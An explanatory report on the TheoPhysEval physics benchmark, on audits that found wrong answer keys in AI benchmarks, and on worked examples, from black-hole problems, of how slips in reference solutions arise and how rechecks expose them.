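# GPT-6-Astra's physics answers that were first marked wrong and then found correct

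## The fifty problems and where their reference answers came from

TheoPhysEval tests how well AI agents solve research problems in theoretical physics without human help. A group of physicists published it in October 2026, with 50 problems whose solutions had never appeared in print. When they graded OpenAI's language model GPT-6-Astra, they at first marked several of its answers wrong. The experts who had supplied those problems then rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors, and in every case the corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer.

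*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes this episode in three sentences, in a passage about the models' mistakes. The episode reached a wider public on 15 October, when Tabarrok's (2026) post *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called it "the most remarkable part" of the work. It is hard to judge without knowing that the physicists were comparing Astra's answers with worked solutions that individual specialists had written and few other people had ever gone through.

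An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it run code, use files and search the web. In this report, "Astra" means GPT-6-Astra running inside Codex, OpenAI's tool environment for programming work. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as state-of-the-art in science and several other fields. A reference solution is the worked solution that came with a problem, and the answer key is the set of final answers from those solutions.

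### What the contributors had to supply

The test grew out of a private experiment. In the spring of 2026, Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, gave a leading AI model a problem he had solved but never published. According to Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, the model got it wrong but did well enough that Raju and a colleague decided to repeat the exercise on a larger scale. They wanted unpublished problems because language models learn from text, much of it from the internet, so if a solution is already online, a correct answer may show only that the model has memorized it.

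Most of the paper's 35 authors are physicists who contributed the problems and solutions. They work in fields ranging from fluid mechanics and the population dynamics of microbes to string theory. One of them, Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, has since said that one of the faulty solutions was his. Four moderators edited the problems, wrote the grading code and ran the test. Two coordinators, Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli, led the project. Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, one of which was tested.

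The organizers asked each contributor for a problem from current research with a known but unpublished solution that was easy to verify and hard to guess. By the paper's estimate, a world expert working without AI could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while an expert in a neighboring specialty would need much longer.

"Easy to verify" means that a grader who has the right answer can quickly tell whether an agent has produced it. The problems differ a good deal in how easily anyone can establish that the answer is right in the first place. In problem §5c, for instance, the agent is given a six-by-six matrix that describes particles on a crystal lattice and must find every point at which its two middle energy levels meet. Anyone who doubts a proposed point can check it by putting its coordinates into the matrix and computing the six levels, though making sure that the list is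 complete takes a wider search. Problem §2b concerns a large community of microbes that consume and secrete nutrients. The agent must find how strongly two sets of random coefficients have to be correlated for the community's response to a small disturbance to stay finite. This threshold is harder to check, because one has to derive it again or simulate the whole community.

The answer to the same problem is "hard to guess" because the threshold must be given to four significant figures. Some answers are easier to guess. Problem §5a requires the central charge of a critical point in a one-dimensional system of fermions. The central charge roughly counts the degrees of freedom at the transition, and for simple systems of this type it is a small multiple of one half. A solver with some background would have a fair chance of guessing it, but must also determine what the critical point turns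 into when the system is disturbed.

Labels like §5a and §2b are the paper's own problem numbers, in which the number stands for a theme and the letter for a problem within it. Theme 1 is classical physics, theme 4 is lattice theories, theme 6 is electronic structure and theme 7 is quantum field theory. Themes 10 and 11 include problems about black holes.

### Where the problems came from

Contributors usually either took a result from their research notes that they had never written up, or changed the parameters of a published calculation so that the method was in the literature but the answer was not. Raju wrote in a blog post, which Kagan-Kans quotes, that contributors had to forgo a possible publication or "undertake a small research project just for us".

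Few people had checked the results that came from private notes. A calculation in a published paper has usually been read by co-authors, a referee, and later readers who try to use the formula and complain when it fails. Any of them can miss an error, but there are several chances to catch it. A page of private notes may have had only one reader, and its author had less reason to recheck it because nothing yet depended on it.

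When a problem uses a published calculation with new parameters, the method is probably safer, but the number in the answer key comes from a case that the paper does not cover. Problem §1c is an example. It concerns small heavy particles in the flow around a pair of vortices that circle each other, a system that Kapoor, Jaganathan and Govindarajan, who also co-wrote TheoPhysEval, had analyzed in a 2024 article. In the usual version, the speed of the flow falls off as 1/r, where r is the distance from a vortex. The problem replaces this with 1/rⁿ, sets n to 1.5, and asks for the areas of the regions from which particles end up on certain stable paths. The article can be used to check the equations of motion, but it gives no values for the new areas.

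Problem §10d involves a similar step. It asks about the Page time of a black hole, which is roughly when the entropy of its radiation stops growing. A 2021 paper by Karch, Raju and several colleagues gives formulas for such a calculation in five dimensions, but the problem is set in four, so the solver has to rework them. Someone adapting a trusted formula can easily keep a factor that applies only to the original case, and peer review of the original paper can't catch that mistake.

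A few problems include an outside standard. The electronic structure problems in theme 6 form a linked series in which the agent builds a program to calculate the properties of atoms and then of a crystal. In the first problem, §6a, the agent must compare its total energies and energy levels for boron and magnesium with tables from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Any program that fails this comparison is wrong. But the graded quantities are different, such as the density of electrons at the nucleus, so the tables are only an indirect check on the answer key.

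The moderators read and edited every problem, which may have caught some mistakes, but they could hardly have solved each one independently. By the paper's estimate, solving the collection afresh would take up to about fifty days of work by fifty suitable experts, and four people who cover all of theoretical physics between them would be much slower. For many of these solutions, an agent's attempt was probably the first independent calculation that anyone had compared with the contributor's.

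Some contributors also used AI tools to solve their own problems, so Kagan-Kans's description of the reference solutions as human-written needs qualifying for part of the collection. An AI tool can remove mistakes from a solution or introduce new ones. If a contributor used a language model and a similar model later reaches the same answer, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct, because the two results are less independent than if the contributor had worked without AI. Chandra and colleagues also used Astra, Gemini and Anthropic's model Opus to write evaluation code, analyze results and help prepare the manuscript.

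### From formulas to numbers

Theoretical physicists often want a formula as their answer, but formulas are hard to grade automatically. Two people can write the same function very differently, and a program that compares the text will mark one of them wrong. The organizers therefore kept the physics of a question, fixed values for its quantities, and had the agent report the number the formula gives for those values.

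The paper's example is a problem about axions, hypothetical low-mass particles that are a candidate for dark matter. In theory, axions can turn into photons, the particles of light. The original question left its parameters as symbols. The test version gives them values, so the answer is two numbers that a short script can compare with the answer key.

Problem §3a is simple enough to follow in full. It comes from computer simulations of a fluid under shear, in which neighboring layers slide past one another. Shearing heats the fluid, so the simulation includes a thermostat, an artificial friction whose strength, α, continually changes to keep the kinetic energy constant. The problem involves only the part of the motion that comes from shear. The task is to find how the friction there, α₁, changes with time, given its initial value C₀ and initial rate of change C₁.

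Differentiating the definition of α₁ gives

dα₁/dt = G − 2α₁²,

where G is proportional to the share of the kinetic energy that belongs to motion across the layers. This share shrinks under the friction according to dG/dt = −2α₁G. Solving the two equations together gives

α₁(t) = (C₀ + gt) / (1 + 2C₀t + gt²), with g = C₁ + 2C₀².

A colleague would be satisfied with the formula, but for the test, the problem sets C₀ = 0.75 and C₁ = 0.25 and asks for α₁ at time 2. Then g is 1.375, and the answer is 3.5/9.5, or about 0.368. An agent that wrote the formula in another form would still report 0.368.

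A single number carries less information than a formula, and a wrong formula could in principle give the right value. Several problems make this less likely by requiring more than one value. Problem §2c, about a random walk, requires the same coefficient at three values of a parameter. Problem §1c combines three areas into one number by multiplying them by different powers of ten and adding the results.

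The accuracy an agent must reach depends on the problem. The lattice problems in theme 4 require an accuracy of about one percent. Problem §5e, about an 18-site magnetic cluster, requires energies to eight decimal places. The electronic structure problems have answer sheets of many lines, and each line has its own tolerance.

With tolerances this tight, whether an answer is accepted depends heavily on conventions, which are choices of sign, normalization or definition that change the reported number without changing the physics. Two physicists with opposite sign conventions can correctly report +1 and −1 for the same quantity. Some of the problems therefore specify their conventions in great detail. The answer to Problem §5d is a Chern number, a whole number that characterizes how the quantum states of a material twist as the momentum varies, and the problem statement gives the exact sum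 that defines its sign. The statement of Problem §6a specifies the formula that the agent must use for one part of the interaction between electrons. It also includes a warning that a common alternative would shift the results by more than the permitted error, so an agent that used the alternative could fail even if it did every later step correctly.

Automatic grading means that nobody has to read hundreds of long solutions and decide how much credit a plausible argument deserves. However, the script only compares the agent's number with the contributor's. If they differ, the agent or the contributor may have made a mistake, or the two may have read the question differently. The script records a failure in all three cases, and only a person who goes back to the derivations can find out which it was.

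### The agents and the conditions of the test

Chandra and colleagues tested five agents, each a pairing of a model with a tool environment that ordinary customers can use:

| Model | Developer | Tool environment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | OpenAI | Codex |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Claude Code |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | Antigravity |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | Codex |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | Claude Code |

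The first three models had come out in September 2026, weeks before the paper. DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The moderators set every model to its highest reasoning effort. They did not use any of the more specialized software for scientific work, and they acknowledge that other pairings of model and environment might do better.

Every agent attempted the problems on a realistic track, where it could search the web and run code, and on an isolated track, where it could run code but had no web access. Chandra and colleagues regard the realistic track as the better guide to an agent's practical use, because they see no reason why a research assistant should have to reinvent published methods. The isolated track shows how much physics a model can reproduce from its training, which mainly interests people who build models. In the electronic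 structure series, the agents received some key papers on both tracks, so the separation was not quite complete.

The moderators ran the isolated agents in sandboxes, software environments whose only internet connection was the link to the model's provider. They then ran an automated analysis of the records of the agents' work and found no sign that any agent had got out of its sandbox.

Each task ran on a modest computer with two virtual processors, 4 gigabytes of memory and 10 gigabytes of storage. Agents had no limit on spending or on the amount of text they produced, but they had 8 hours per problem, or 20 hours for the linked electronic structure problems. If an agent ran out of time, the moderators counted that as no answer. Nobody gave the agents hints. In ordinary research a physicist would look at a first attempt and ask for corrections, and Chandra and colleagues expect that even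 the weakest of the five would improve substantially with such feedback.

To save time and money, they ran the full set only once per agent on each track, which makes the results somewhat noisy. A language model normally chooses its words partly by chance, so the same agent can solve a problem on one run and miss it on the next. With 50 problems, each one is worth two percentage points. They ask readers to keep this uncertainty in mind, and have posted the full prompts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, so that anyone can rerun the test to get a firmer figure.

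## Wrong answer keys found in earlier tests of AI, up to September 2026

Rerunning TheoPhysEval would reduce the effect of luck on an agent's score, but if the answer key had a wrong entry, an agent that solved that problem correctly would be marked wrong on every run. By September 2026, auditors had found faulty questions and answers in many earlier tests of AI, including some that their makers had reviewed at length.

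### Physicists regrade six benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of problems for comparing models. In 2026, leading models still scored low on the harder physics benchmarks, although physicists who used the models in their own work reported strong results. Ansari, Sun and colleagues, most of them at Yale University, investigated this mismatch in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026). They had physicists check whether the answers marked wrong on six benchmarks were actually wrong.

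UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics consist of exercises and exam-style problems, some at the level of the Physics Olympiad. Specialists wrote new questions for the other three: the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a 2,500-question test of expert knowledge in many subjects; CMT-Benchmark, on condensed matter theory; and CritPt, on research problems from most areas of physics.

The reviewers gave each case one of three labels. A model error is a wrong answer to a sound question. A grader error is a right answer that the grading program failed to recognize. On PHYBench, for example, the program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. A benchmark error is a fault in the question or its reference solution.

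One benchmark error in HLE concerns four distant stars. To one observer, every pair of them appears the same angle apart. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle and star 3 at 135 degrees to both. The question asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where θᵢⱼ is the angle that the second observer sees between stars i and j. In relativity, a change of observer multiplies 1 − cos θᵢⱼ by one factor for star i and another for star j. All of these factors cancel in the combination

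(1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃) / [(1 − cos θ₃₄)(1 − cos θ₁₂)],

so it has the same value for both observers. For the first observer it is 1, because all the angles are equal. The requested ratio is therefore (1 − cos 90°)/(1 − cos 135°), which is 2 − √2, or about 0.586. That was the model's answer. The key had −√2, which is impossible, since 1 − cos θ is never negative. According to the reviewer, the reference solution had the right algebra and went wrong in the final arithmetic.

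On four of the benchmarks, the reviewers looked only at the 250 of 502 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed in a separate run. Physics PhD students attributed 143 of those failures (57%) to benchmark errors, 95 (38%) to grader errors and 12 (5%) to the model. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, a specialist reviewed every question regardless of the model's answer.

| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Benchmark errors | GPT-5.6-Sol before | GPT-5.6-Sol after |
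|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 of 100 | 13 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 of 100 | 26 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 22 of 100 | 18 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE, physics | 98 of 202 | 86 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 of 50 | 30 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The scores are averages over four attempts, or five for the first CritPt figure. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also gained on every benchmark.

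The gains on HLE and PHYBench have different causes. On HLE, the reviewers removed the 86 faulty questions. If the model had scored zero on those questions, removing them would have raised its score from 47% to about 82%, which is more than the actual gain. The same calculation for PHYBench gives only about 30%, so most of the rise to 90% came from better grading. Removing only questions the model failed can also inflate its score, because nobody checks for cases in which it matched a wrong key.

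The column of benchmark errors also overstates how many keys were wrong, because it includes ambiguous questions and missing assumptions. For example, one CritPt problem about a magnetic model did not specify which of two common definitions of spin to use, and the choice changes the energy by a factor of four. The reviewers found only 20 of CMT-Benchmark's 50 questions sound, yet GPT-5.6-Sol's original score was equivalent to about 30 correct answers, so it must have received credit on at least ten or so faulty questions. In many of those, the printed answer was probably the one most solvers would give, and the problem was the question's wording.

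Individual labels are less certain than the totals. Two reviewers independently labeled 196 of the 250 failures and agreed on 71% of them; a third review settled the rest. Most disagreements were about whether to blame the question or the grading program, but in 22 cases one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not. The students could also see an AI-generated preliminary review, which may have influenced some of their decisions.

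The models did make real mistakes, sometimes consistently. One HLE question about particle physics diagrams requires the sum of three symmetry factors. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the factors 48, 16 and 128 but then added their reciprocals instead. Getting the same answer from a model repeatedly is therefore weak evidence that the key is wrong.

### What a final answer can hide

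Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) also examined HLE's physics questions in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study of how well AI models check one another's reasoning. They closely reviewed 99 questions that required several steps of reasoning and an exact answer, and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or made no physical sense.

That is 16%, compared with the 43% of HLE physics questions that Ansari and colleagues labeled faulty. The two studies selected questions differently. The 16% figure counts only bad reference answers, so it is the better estimate of how often a key is wrong, at least for questions of this type.

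The main experiment used 79 of the questions, with the answer key corrected where necessary. Three models each solved every question in numbered steps, producing 237 solutions. Two AI models, one of which had also written a third of the solutions, then looked for the first false step in each. Physicists did the same for 174 of the solutions, and the lead author settled the disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 contained an error in the reasoning.

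Most of these errors were in side remarks or in attempts that the model later abandoned or repaired, or were slips that did not affect the requested result. The argument for the answer itself failed in only two solutions. One was for a question that asked how many energy-like values in a theory with extra dimensions lie below 14. The model wrongly assumed that the values come in identical pairs. The two relevant values are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still right. Asking for the values to four digits would have exposed the mistake, which supports the decision to ask for precise numbers in TheoPhysEval.

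Grading by the final answer also leads to far fewer disputes among markers. In a pilot with six annotators, pairs agreed 93% of the time on whether a final answer was correct, but only 43% of the time on exactly which step contained the first error. Marking the reasoning would, however, catch answers that were right by luck.

Yeadon and colleagues also tested how a wrong answer key affects an AI checker. They gave seven models 50 sound solutions, along with a false answer to each question that was described as known to be correct. The share of solutions in which the models reported an error rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly rejected cases, the model blamed a step in the middle of the derivation, although no step was wrong according to the study's labels.

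Models also passed faulty solutions that agreed with a false key. In 177 cases, a model found a solution's exact first error when it was shown no answer. In 98 of those cases, it passed the same solution when given a false key that matched the solution's conclusion. An AI reviewer that starts from the reference answer may therefore accept a mistake in it. Ansari's team asked the reviewers of CritPt and CMT-Benchmark to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution, which gives some protection against the same bias in people.

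### CritPt and TPBench

Chandra and colleagues name CritPt and TPBench among the earlier benchmarks with research-level physics. They point out that such tests also include easier problems, and that most do not give agents all the tools they would have in practice.

CritPt is the earlier test most like TheoPhysEval. For *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) collected 71 unpublished challenges from more than 50 physicists, who based them on their own research. The team published one as an example and kept the solutions to the other 70 private. Contributors had to supply a step-by-step solution, often more detailed than a journal paper. People with a physics PhD, or working toward one, then reviewed each challenge in several stages. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says the expert review took more than 40 hours per challenge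 on average.

The best model without tools, GPT-5, solved 5.7% of the challenges in 2025. By late 2026 the top score on the original set was 35.7%, from Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*, which reports the company's own runs of the test. The audits suggest that much of the remaining gap comes from faults in the challenges rather than the models' physics. Ansari and colleagues found faults in 21 of the 56 challenges they reviewed. They also report that Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 problem statements, and that Claude Fable 5.2's predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 88.4% on the corrected version.

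Faulty questions explain only a small part of the difference. When Ansari's team ran GPT-5.6-Sol on the 56 challenges with the wording unchanged, it already scored 82.6%, compared with the 32.3% that Artificial Analysis had measured on the full set. The team did not have the official solutions, so its reviewers derived their own. They were allowed to use AI tools, so their solutions may be less independent of the models than purely human ones. The team attributes most of the gap to differences in how the two evaluations were run. These could include an overly strict grading program, errors in the official key, or the coding tools that GPT-5.6-Sol had in only one of them. Tools can't explain the whole gap, because Gemini 3.1 Pro used none and still rose from 17.7% to 54.6%.

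CritPt's makers have since released a revised version, CritPt v2. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists a hard subset of 40 of its problems among the tests used for the company's overall ranking. It also lists HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 HLE questions.

*Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller, older set of 57 problems at five levels of difficulty, mainly in cosmology and high-energy theory. Only 11 are at research level, and each of those is about the size of one nontrivial step in a publication. The standard for a solution was that an expert reader should have no objections. This is a weaker check than having the expert solve the problem independently, because a reader can overlook a missing factor of two in a plausible argument. In early 2025 the strongest model, o3-mini, solved only a few of the research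 problems, but that is little evidence of how models from late 2026 would do.

### Audits in other fields

The largest correction of a research-level test came in mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult unpublished problems that Epoch AI runs with OpenAI's support. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid, and had people review them before it changed the scores. A month later, the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) listed 135 problems as corrected and 12 as removed. The wiki systems-analysis.ru puts the original total at 350, which means 42% were corrected or removed. As in the physics audits, this figure covers faulty questions as well as faulty answers.

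In 2025, the research organization FutureHouse audited the chemistry and biology questions in HLE. According to the title of its report, which Ansari and colleagues cite, about 30% of the answers are "likely wrong".

One earlier audit produced MMLU-Redux, a re-annotated version of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. A review doesn't always find every defect. Software engineers had already screened the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, when later audits found more defects in benchmarks of that kind.

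### The ceiling on a perfect score

If a fraction e of the answers in a key are wrong, a solver that gets every problem right will score 1 − e, because the grading script will reject its answer wherever the key is wrong. With 50 problems and e = 10%, the key has five wrong answers and the perfect solver scores 45 out of 50, or 90%.

A solver who gets only a fraction a of the problems right has an expected score of a(1 − e). This assumes that the solver does equally well on the problems with good and bad keys, and never gives the same wrong answer as the key. The second assumption is reasonable for numerical answers with several digits but fails for multiple-choice questions. The table applies the formula to 50 problems with five wrong keys.

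| Solver's true accuracy | Expected answers marked right | Expected answers marked wrong | Correct answers among those marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.5 | 27.5 | 2.5 (9%) |
| 90% | 40.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 (47%) |
| 98% | 44.1 | 5.9 | 4.9 (83%) |
| 100% | 45 | 5 | 5 (100%) |

Wrong answer keys take five percentage points off the weakest solver's already low score, and they are hard to notice among its more than two dozen real failures. For a solver at 98%, most of the apparent failures are errors in the key. Wrong keys also narrow the gap between strong solvers, so two with true scores of 90% and 100% appear to score 81% and 90%.

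When an answer key has errors, a solver can score higher than a perfect solver only by giving some of the key's wrong answers. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Tier 4 originally had 50 problems, and Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of them. If just five of those 19 had wrong answers in the original key, a perfect solver would have scored 90% against that key, and a score of 98% would have been suspicious.

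Even a small test is likely to have an error in its answer key unless each answer is very reliable. If each of 50 answers independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 99.5%. At 2% per answer, it is still 64%.

Errors in an answer key are also easier to find with a strong solver. If the solver scores 50%, experts would have to rework 27 or 28 rejected answers to find the two or three that were right. If it scores near the top, they would have only five or six to rework, few enough to send back to the people who wrote the solutions, as the TheoPhysEval group did.

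## How a small slip produces a wrong reference answer, and how a recheck exposes it

When an agent's answer disagrees with the key, the contributor has to find the line where the two calculations first differ. Chandra and colleagues don't describe the errors that the rechecks found or name the affected problems. Two problems from the test, §11a and §10d, show how such errors can arise and how they can be found. No source identifies either problem as one whose solution the experts corrected, and the slips below are hypothetical unless the text says who made them.

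### A missing factor in a black hole problem

Problem §11a concerns the region right next to the horizon of certain black holes. There, four-dimensional spacetime splits into two two-dimensional spaces, each with the same curvature everywhere. One contains time and the direction toward the black hole, and has a length scale L. The other is the horizon itself, with a length scale R. Their curvatures are k/L² and k̃/R², where k and k̃ are numbers whose signs determine the type of space:

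- If k is positive, the first space is de Sitter space (dS₂), which expands like a universe with dark energy. If k is negative, it is anti-de Sitter space (AdS₂), and if k is zero, it is flat.
- If k̃ is positive, the horizon is a sphere (S₂). If k̃ is negative, it is a surface that curves like a saddle, and if k̃ is zero, it is a flat torus.

Two more quantities determine the sizes. V is the potential energy of the scalar fields that fill the space, and V_BH, the black-hole potential, represents the effect of electric and magnetic charges.

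The prompt supplies the equations for the most familiar case, AdS₂ × S₂, and asks for a version that covers every combination. The two equations that fix the sizes are

2k̃/R² = V + V_BH/R⁴

2k/L² = V − V_BH/R⁴.

Setting k = −1 and k̃ = 1 gives back the prompt's own equations. For the graded answer, the prompt sets k = 3, k̃ = 2, V = 3/4 and V_BH = 1. With x = 1/R², the first equation becomes

x² − 4x + 3/4 = 0,

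which has the solutions x = 0.1972 and x = 3.8028. The second equation becomes 6/L² = 3/4 − x². The left side has to be positive, which rules out the larger solution. The answer is therefore R = 2.252 and L = 2.905. All five agents passed this problem on both tracks, so the final key very probably has these values.

Now suppose a contributor starts from the equations for a sphere, puts k into the second equation, and forgets to put k̃ into the first. The left side of the first equation stays at 2/R², and the quadratic becomes x² − 2x + 3/4 = 0. Its usable solution is x = 1/2, which gives R = 1.414 and L = 3.464. Both lengths are real and about the right size, so neither looks suspicious.

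Adding the two correct equations gives a simple test:

k/L² = V − k̃/R².

With the faulty values, the left side is 3/12 = 0.25 and the right side is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, so something is wrong. But the test works only if the contributor gets this relation from somewhere other than the faulty equations. Adding the faulty equations gives k/L² = V − 1/R², which the faulty values satisfy, with 0.25 on both sides.

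The relation can be reached in at least two independent ways. First, in four dimensions, the charges change the curvatures of the two spaces by equal and opposite amounts, so their effect cancels in the sum and only V remains. Second, *Supersymmetric black holes and attractors in gauged supergravity with hypermultiplets* (2015) gives the same relation for AdS₂ with any type of horizon, with the horizon's curvature appearing explicitly.

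The prompt also requires solvers to verify that their general equations reduce to the original ones for k = −1 and k̃ = 1. This check can't detect the slip, because a missing factor of k̃ makes no difference when k̃ is 1. A flat horizon, with k̃ = 0, is a much better test. As *Supersymmetric black holes and attractors in gauged supergravity with hypermultiplets* points out, AdS₂ can occur with a flat horizon only if V is negative, but the faulty equations allow it with V = 3/4, for example with R = 0.816 and L = 1.155.

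### The same wrong radius from three different mistakes

A contributor could also go wrong by copying a correct equation from a paper with different conventions. *d=4 Black Hole Attractors in N=2 Supergravity with Fayet-Iliopoulos Terms* (2008) has equations for AdS₂ × S₂ that look almost the same as the prompt's but lack the factors of 2 on the left. *Black hole attractors and U(1) Fayet-Iliopoulos gaugings* (2021) extends them to other horizons in the same form. The potentials in both papers have a different normalization, so using these equations with the prompt's values for V and V_BH gives the wrong results, R = 1.414 and L = 2.449.

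In this case the reduction requested in the prompt does help, because the missing 2s are obvious once the solver sets k = −1 and k̃ = 1 and compares the result with the original equations.

A third mistake is to assume k = k̃ = 1, which gives a wrong answer even if the algebra is correct. The prompt first introduces k and k̃ as numbers that can be −1, 0 or +1, then sets them to 3 and 2 for the requested "dS₂ × S₂" solution. A specialist may see that label and use 1 for both, since those are the standard values for these two spaces. This gives R = 1.414 and L = 2.

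| Calculation | R | L | k/L² | V − k̃/R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the prompt states it | 2.252 | 2.905 | 0.356 | 0.356 |
| k̃ missing from the first equation | 1.414 | 3.464 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Equations without the factors of 2 | 1.414 | 2.449 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| k and k̃ both taken as 1 | 1.414 | 2.000 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The values in the last row pass the test because they correctly solve a slightly different problem. The contributor could repeat the derivation, check every limiting case and compute the values to twenty digits without finding anything wrong. Only the problem statement shows that k should have been 3 and k̃ should have been 2.

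The unusual values may come from converting the formulas to numbers. The standard values would have given √2 and 2, which are easier to guess. But the unusual values could also cause a misunderstanding. With k̃ = 2, R is no longer the sphere's ordinary radius, which is R/√2, or 1.592. The ordinary radius of the de Sitter space is L/√3, or 1.677. A solver who reported those two radii would be marked wrong despite having the physics right.

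All three mistakes give R = 1.414 because each replaces the 4 in the quadratic with a 2. If the test had asked only for R, a contributor comparing a wrong key with an agent's answer would have had little idea where to look for the mistake. The value of L is different in each case, so it shows which mistake was made.

### From five dimensions to four

The algebra in §11a takes a few minutes to repeat. Problem §10d, on the Page time of a black hole, requires numerical work, where a small error can go unnoticed in many more places.

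The problem's model has one more dimension than the black holes it describes. Two branes, which are surfaces with gravity on them, meet along an edge called the defect. A black string, which is a black hole stretched along the extra dimension, runs between the branes. The entropy measures how strongly two parts of the system at the defect are entangled. It is proportional to the area of the smallest surface that starts at the defect and meets certain conditions.

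Two surfaces could be the smallest. One passes through the horizon to a matching defect on the other side, and its area grows with time. The other ends on a brane, and its area stays constant. For the branes in this problem, the surface through the horizon is smaller at first, so the entropy grows. At the Page time, its area reaches that of the surface that ends on a brane, and the entropy is constant from then on.

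*Information Transfer with a Gravitating Bath* (Geng, Karch, Raju and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2021) contains this calculation. Many of its formulas hold for any number of dimensions, but most of its numerical work is in five. In the four-dimensional test problem, both branes are at an angle of π/10. Karch has called a faulty solution his own, but it may not be the one for §10d. Chandra and colleagues write that it was Raju who adapted the calculation.

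They call the change of dimension straightforward but say it "requires some care". It affects several quantities. In the table, u is the distance from the defect, μ is the angle around it, and ε is a small cutoff that keeps the areas finite. The first four rows use units in which the horizon is at u = 1.

| Quantity | Five dimensions | Four dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Function h that vanishes at the horizon | 1 − u³ | 1 − u² |
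| Weight of each piece of a surface's area | 1/(u sin μ)³ | 1/(u sin μ)² |
| Infinite part of the area to subtract | 1/(2ε²) | 1/ε |
| Remaining initial area of the surface through the horizon | 0.351 | 0 |
| Position of the horizon at temperature 1/(2π) | u = 1.5 | u = 1 |
| Angle above which no brane surface of finite size exists | 0.987 | about 0.65 |

The entries for four dimensions follow from the general formulas, except for the horizon's position, which follows from the slope of h at the horizon. Three coefficients in the differential equation for the shape of the surface also change, from 2, 3 and 1/2 in five dimensions to 1, 2 and 1 in four.

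A solver who changes some of these and misses others still gets a smooth surface and a reasonable-looking time. For example, someone who correctly replaces every cube with a square but keeps the five-dimensional relation between temperature and horizon puts the horizon at 1.5 instead of 1. Every length and time in the problem scales with the horizon's position, so the reported Page time is 50% too long.

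On the realistic track, where agents could look up the earlier paper, Gemini and GLM made an error of this general type by using its five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. On the isolated track, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek calculated the lengths of curves instead of the areas of surfaces, which the problem requires. In the table's terms, they used 1/(u sin μ) to the first power. DeepSeek also failed on the realistic track. Astra and Opus solved the problem on both tracks.

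### Shooting at the defect

Even with the right equations, finding the surface that ends on a brane takes some work. One end of the surface has to start at the defect and the other has to meet the brane at a right angle, but a standard numerical method needs all of its starting information at one end.

The usual remedy is the shooting method. Geng and colleagues start at the brane, because the right angle fixes the initial direction there. They guess a starting point on the brane, follow the equation toward the defect and check whether the surface reaches it. If it misses, they adjust the starting point and repeat. For each brane angle below the limit in the table, exactly one starting point works.

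The endpoints are hard to compute because some terms in the equations become infinite there. The area diverges at the defect, where u goes to zero, and 1/h diverges at the horizon, where h goes to zero. A program therefore has to stop a short distance from each endpoint and use a series approximation for the rest. If the series has a wrong coefficient, or the program stops too early, the final time will be wrong too.

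Raju needed about a day for the calculation, even though he had co-written the earlier paper. Chandra and colleagues estimate that before modern agents existed, other experts with the right background would have needed several days. Astra wrote only about 13,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on each track.

In four dimensions, the result can be checked without the shooting method. When h is 1 − u², the black string has the same local geometry as empty anti-de Sitter space. At the initial moment, this gives the problem an extra rotational symmetry, so one quantity stays constant along the surface, like a planet's angular momentum as it orbits. The surface's shape and area then follow from ordinary integrals.

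For an angle of π/10, the surface meets the brane at u = 0.948. At the start, its area is about 2.48 larger than the area of the one-sided half of the surface through the horizon. The area of that half grows by 2.48 in a time of about 5.50, which is the Page time. A shooting program that gives a noticeably different number has a mistake or uses a different convention.

Counting the surfaces inconsistently can easily introduce such a difference. The full surface through the horizon has two halves, and the surface that ends on a brane has two copies, one on each side. A fair comparison uses one half and one copy, or both halves and both copies, as Geng and colleagues explain in a footnote. Comparing both halves with a single copy gives a Page time of about 3.0.

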